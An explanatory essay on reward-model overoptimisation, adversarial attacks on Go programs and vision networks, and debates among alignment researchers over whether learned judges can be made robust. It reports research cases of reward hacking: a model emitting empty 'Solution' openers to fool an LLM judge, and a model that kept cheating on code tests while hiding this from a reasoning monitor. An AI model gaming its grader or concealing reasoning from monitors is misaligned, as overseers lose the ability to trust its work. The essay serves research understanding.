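The example assumes errors that are rare and total. If they are common and mild, searching harder still finds better plans. Suppose each score is a plan's true quality plus an error, both drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best score among a billion plans is about 8.5, and on average half of that is error, so the chosen plan's true quality is about 4.2. That is much lower than its score but far higher than a random plan's quality. Decision analysts call this kind of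 shortfall the optimiser's curse. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are heavy-tailed, taking extreme values much more often than normal ones do, a system can reach arbitrarily high scores with no gain in true quality. This can happen even under a penalty for straying from its starting behaviour. The reward models they examined seemed to have light tails.

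### Pushing a learned reward

Chatbot developers routinely run this kind of search. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict those choices. Then they train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to grade every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the large model's choices. They then searched for answers that a small model scored highly and treated the large model's score as the true score.

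They searched in two ways. The simpler one, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The other, reinforcement learning, changes the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases the true score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the curve fitted the formula

true score = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants estimated from the data, and d measures how far the search has moved the chatbot's answers from its original ones. d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For best-of-n, this divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. For reinforcement learning, ln d replaces the second d in the formula.

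With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when the system keeps the best of about 1,400 answers. At a billion answers, the formula gives 0.5, and at about 200 billion it gives zero, the score of an answer chosen without any search. The real experiments stopped at tens of thousands of answers, so the formula's values beyond that range are extrapolations.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak true score. A penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot did not improve the true score at a given distance, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. Because a large network stood in for people, the experiment measured only the errors the small models made in copying it. With real people, their own mistakes would add to those errors.

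Several teams have since tried to improve the judge. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combined several reward models and got better results than with one, but some errors survived because all the models made them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested a method close to one Christiano had proposed to Yudkowsky. The team repeatedly collected fresh comparisons of the latest chatbot's outputs and retrained the reward model. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but so did the gains. This supports Christiano's expectation about average performance, in a setting where mistakes along the way do no lasting harm.

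False winners can be simple. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a language model judged whether answers matched a reference solution. The model in training stopped solving the problems and wrote only short openers, such as "Solution", which the judge often marked as correct. The team learned of this weakness only through the training run, and then removed most of it by adding such empty answers, labelled as wrong, to the judge's training data.

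A judge that reads a model's reasoning can fail less visibly. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat on the tests that checked its code. Before any training against the monitor, a weaker model that read the written reasoning, it caught 95 per cent of the cheating, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor that saw only the model's actions. The team then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, and under strong enough training the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the monitor missed it.

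### Superhuman programs that lose at Go

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points to the board game Go as evidence that a judge's errors do not necessarily disappear once it becomes good enough. The paper observes that safety researchers had often assumed they would.

KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, combines a learned judge of positions with a search through possible moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well in general. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. When KataGo examined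 ten million positions per move, the opponent still won 72 per cent of games.

The errors were simple enough for people to exploit. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. Vague labels or invisible pixel changes cannot explain these errors, because the rules of Go determine who has won and both players see the whole board.

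Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had already trained it on hand-made positions that contained the trick, but a new attacker beat that version 91 per cent of the time. The team then ran nine rounds of training an attacker and training KataGo against it, and a fresh attacker beat the resulting network 81 per cent of the time. They also replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which lost 78 per cent of its games to a new attacker. The three figures come from different test conditions, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so training on some examples of the trick had not taught the networks to recognise it in general.

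KataGo also supports a more optimistic view. Its search uses the flawed judge thousands of times per move, yet searching more makes it stronger against ordinary opponents. The search concentrates on moves that a second part of the network rates as plausible, and it checks each one against the opponent's likely replies. This kind of search can evidently work well despite serious errors in the judge, at least until someone steers the game towards those errors.

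### Drawing a face and maximising a face score

Around the time of the first Go results, a debate began about whether the search argument applies to AI systems. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) discussed Yudkowsky's older claim that human value is fragile. According to this claim, an AI that had learned everything people want except their dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.

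Grace replied that this shows only what happens when a whole component is missing. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Networks trained on many examples make smaller errors. Almost none of the portraits on a website of computer-generated faces had blatant anatomical errors, although Grace once saw a face of green goo. If AI learned her values as well as it had learned faces, she thought it might carry them out better than she does. She also asked how closely an AI's values need to match a person's, since people's values differ from one another too. She made an exception for a system that only pretends to share its makers' goals, whose real goals could be almost anything.

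Critics answered that drawing a face is a different task from maximising a face score. A generator turns random numbers into a picture that resembles its training photographs. A planner that relies on a judge searches for the plan with the highest score. The equivalent for faces is to search for the picture that a classifier scores highest as a face. With an ordinary classifier, this search produces something like the static and patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved in 2014.

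Grace's defenders said that nobody makes faces this way, and that setting all of a generator's random inputs to zero, their most probable value, gives a normal face. The critics replied that someone who wants an excellent essay wants the best one by some standard, not the most probable one, which might be a single word. So they need a standard that still works at the extremes.

A compromise is to use the generator and the judge together. Suppose the generator produces a plan x with probability p(x) and the judge gives it a score s(x). The system then draws plans with a probability proportional to

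p(x) · exp(s(x)/τ)

where a smaller τ gives the judge more influence. In the earlier example, let ordinary plans score 0 and all winners score 10. With τ = 1, each winner becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. False winners then make up about 2 per cent of the plans drawn, and nearly all the others are ordinary. With τ = 0.5, the factor is e²⁰, about 485 million, and 99 per cent of the plans are false winners.

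In both cases there are a hundred false winners for every true one. Staying close to the generator therefore protects the system mainly by limiting it to ordinary plans. The critics objected that this gives up quality for typicality, because they expected useful plans for new problems to be atypical. One critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces if a face score guided it. The compromise works much better when the generator already produces excellent plans fairly often, as a generator trained on faces produces excellent faces.

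The critics had also challenged Grace's side to show a picture that maximises a face score and still looks human. Salvatore and colleagues obtained recognisable animals from the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, which partly meets that challenge. These results suggest that the gap between drawing a picture and maximising a score narrows as the judge becomes more robust, though the search produced recognisable animals for only a few classes of small pictures.

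Another objection is that the labels can be wrong. People recognise faces almost perfectly, but they can easily approve of a plan that would turn out badly, and an AI that learned their approval perfectly would learn these mistakes too. Some critics added that they had never doubted that a very capable AI would understand human values. They doubted that it would act on them, and success at learning faces is little evidence that it would.

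Davis returned to the subject in early 2026, in an exchange about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Davis thought that training on large amounts of human writing arguably helps alignment a great deal, because the network learns to produce similar writing without anyone having to list what people value. Davis also thought the danger grows as more of AI's abilities come from reinforcement learning, where developers can specify the reward wrongly. In the earlier dispute's terms, this is a shift from drawing faces towards maximising a face score.

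### Whether an agent has to look for its judge's errors

Alex Turner, another AI-safety researcher, accepted that a powerful search would defeat any learned judge. In 2022 he was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a judge that could withstand a planner of similar intelligence. He concluded that developers should stop building systems that need such a judge. His essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

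Turner compared a child who wants to work hard at school with one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. The two behave alike at first. As the second child grows cleverer, he discovers ways to raise his mother's opinion of him without working, and he has every reason to use them. The first child has no such reason, because fooling his mother or himself would not get the work done.

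Similarly, an AI whose goal is to make diamonds would predict that searching for plans that fool its own judgement leads to fewer diamonds, so it would avoid that search. Turner noted that the problem with judges is just as bad for simple goals, such as planting flowers, as for complicated human values. He took this as a sign that the problem comes from the design rather than the goal.

One reply was that an agent of the first kind also compares plans and picks the one that looks best, so it too favours plans it has overrated. Turner agreed that no agent can avoid this entirely but thought the effect would be small for one that considers a few sensible plans. The normal model from earlier supports him, since the best of three plans is overrated by about 0.6 on average and the best of a billion by about 4.2. His answer depends on how many plans an agent considers and how it comes up with them.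 If competition rewards wider searches, wanting the right thing will not be enough to keep the overrating small.

The results of Gao and colleagues also show that a system can exploit its judge's errors without wanting to. Best-of-n has no goals and simply generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, yet the true score still fell once n was large enough. Turner's argument explains why an agent would not deliberately hunt for errors. This addresses an important part of the danger, but not the errors that a search exploits unintentionally.

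Other critics pointed out that Turner's plan is also demanding, because a powerful AI with slightly wrong values might compete with people for resources, just as one with a slightly wrong judge might manipulate the judge. Turner thought an AI's values could tolerate more error than a judge could. An AI that prefers pink diamonds and one that prefers white ones will both make diamonds, while an AI that only wants a high diamond rating may make none. This is plausible for diamonds, but no experiment has tested it for the values people would want a powerful AI to have.

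Quintin Pope, who shares much of Turner's outlook, argued in 2023 that alignment cannot require perfect robustness, because people don't have it. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone act badly. People with good values avoid such situations when they can, and Pope thought developers could more easily train an AI to do the same than make it immune to every attack. He also thought computer security was a misleading model for alignment. Attackers adapt, so a defence that stops 99 per cent of new attacks soon stops almost none. Pope argued that a training method that gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time doesn't have to withstand this kind of adaptation, since the attempts to trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules came from users rather than from ChatGPT itself.

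It is harder to say how to give an AI such values. Pope's short answer was to avoid rewarding it for bad actions, though he granted that this is difficult when the reward comes from a trained model whose exact shape nobody knows. A critic objected that an AI never rewarded for a certain bad action in training might still discover it later, in a world unlike its training. The experiments of Baker and colleagues raise a related difficulty, because training favoured whatever got past the monitor even though nobody was attacking the model from outside. A training process can therefore produce behaviour that defeats a fixed judge without being an intelligent opponent.

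### Whether better training can iron out the errors

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Davis found the evidence on adversarial examples mildly hopeful. Small changes designed to fool adversarially trained networks had also changed what people saw, which suggested that those networks had come closer to human vision. Davis took this as a clue that non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry explain most adversarial examples, and that better methods, perhaps with more computing power, could remove them. Davis offered this as a non-expert's impression and asked readers to point out what it missed.

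One reply in that thread argued that adversarial training may only treat symptoms, and that it does not carry over to a judge of plans. The method needs a description of what the attacker may do. For images, this can be "change each colour value by at most 8/255", but for an AI that optimises the whole world, the description would have to allow nearly anything. The method also needs the right label for every altered input. Researchers can usually keep the original label for a slightly altered image, but nobody has a measure of distance between plans or possible futures that would make this safe. Asking people about each new case would be slow and expensive, and their judgements may have adversarial examples too.

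In Go, the rules specify what an attacker may do and who has won, so adversarial training had everything that the reply said it would lack for plans. Attackers still won most games against the defended programs. Meeting both requirements is therefore not enough to make a judge robust, at least with the methods and amount of training that Tseng and colleagues used. The retrained reward models of Wolf and colleagues are more encouraging, because they needed no description of the attack. The search supplied the inputs, and fresh comparisons supplied the labels. But errors between rounds were acceptable in that experiment, and it had a dependable source of labels.

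In the same reply, the writer argued that networks attend too much to fine detail and too little to overall shape. Another participant answered that this bias fades as networks grow. A vision transformer with 22 billion weights went by shape in 87 per cent of cases where shape and texture pointed to different labels, compared with 96 per cent for people. The first writer suspected that developers had aimed for this result and that size alone had not produced it, and worried that progress had taken a decade or more, since there might not be that much time for correction with the first very powerful AI systems.

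### Robust vision as a small version of alignment

Stanislav Fort, who worked on both of the studies that measured how many pictures a network confidently gives one label, argued for using vision as a testing ground for AI alignment. *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024) compares teaching a machine to recognise what a picture shows with teaching it to judge what is good. People can do both but cannot spell out how, so developers rely on examples. The trained machine matches people's judgements on nearly all ordinary cases but may still have rare errors close to every input.

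Fort thought adversarial training could not scale, because it finds and corrects bad cases one at a time and there are far too many possible pictures to cover. He compared it to chatbot guardrails, which users routinely get around. He hoped to learn from human vision instead. He believes changes as small as those that fool networks could not, in general, fool people, though nobody can test this directly.

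His own attempt combined a network's predictions for one picture at several resolutions. He reported robustness that matched or exceeded the best known, without adversarial training and with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Later in 2024, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the method in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They found that its randomness had kept earlier attacks from finding useful gradients. Attacks adapted to the method cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62 per cent to well under 20 per cent.

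That outcome fits a warning from Nicholas Carlini, who helped break ten detectors in 2017 and was on the team that tested Fort's method. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini presented his field's history as a "cautionary tale". Fort quotes a blunter remark from a 2024 workshop, where Carlini said that the field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and "got nowhere". Carlini added that alignment researchers have a harder problem and less time. "Nowhere" is too harsh for adversarial training, which has made real progress on CIFAR-10, but it is accurate for most other defences.

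Pope's argument suggests that the comparison with vision might fail because an image classifier has to accept whatever picture an attacker sends, while the makers of an AI system can decide how widely it searches and how much weight to give its judge. But vision may be easier in another way, since people can tell at a glance whether a picture still shows a cat. Fort still made the comparison in 2026, when he, Salvatore and Ganguli described adversarial examples as a case of "exponential misalignment" between networks and people.
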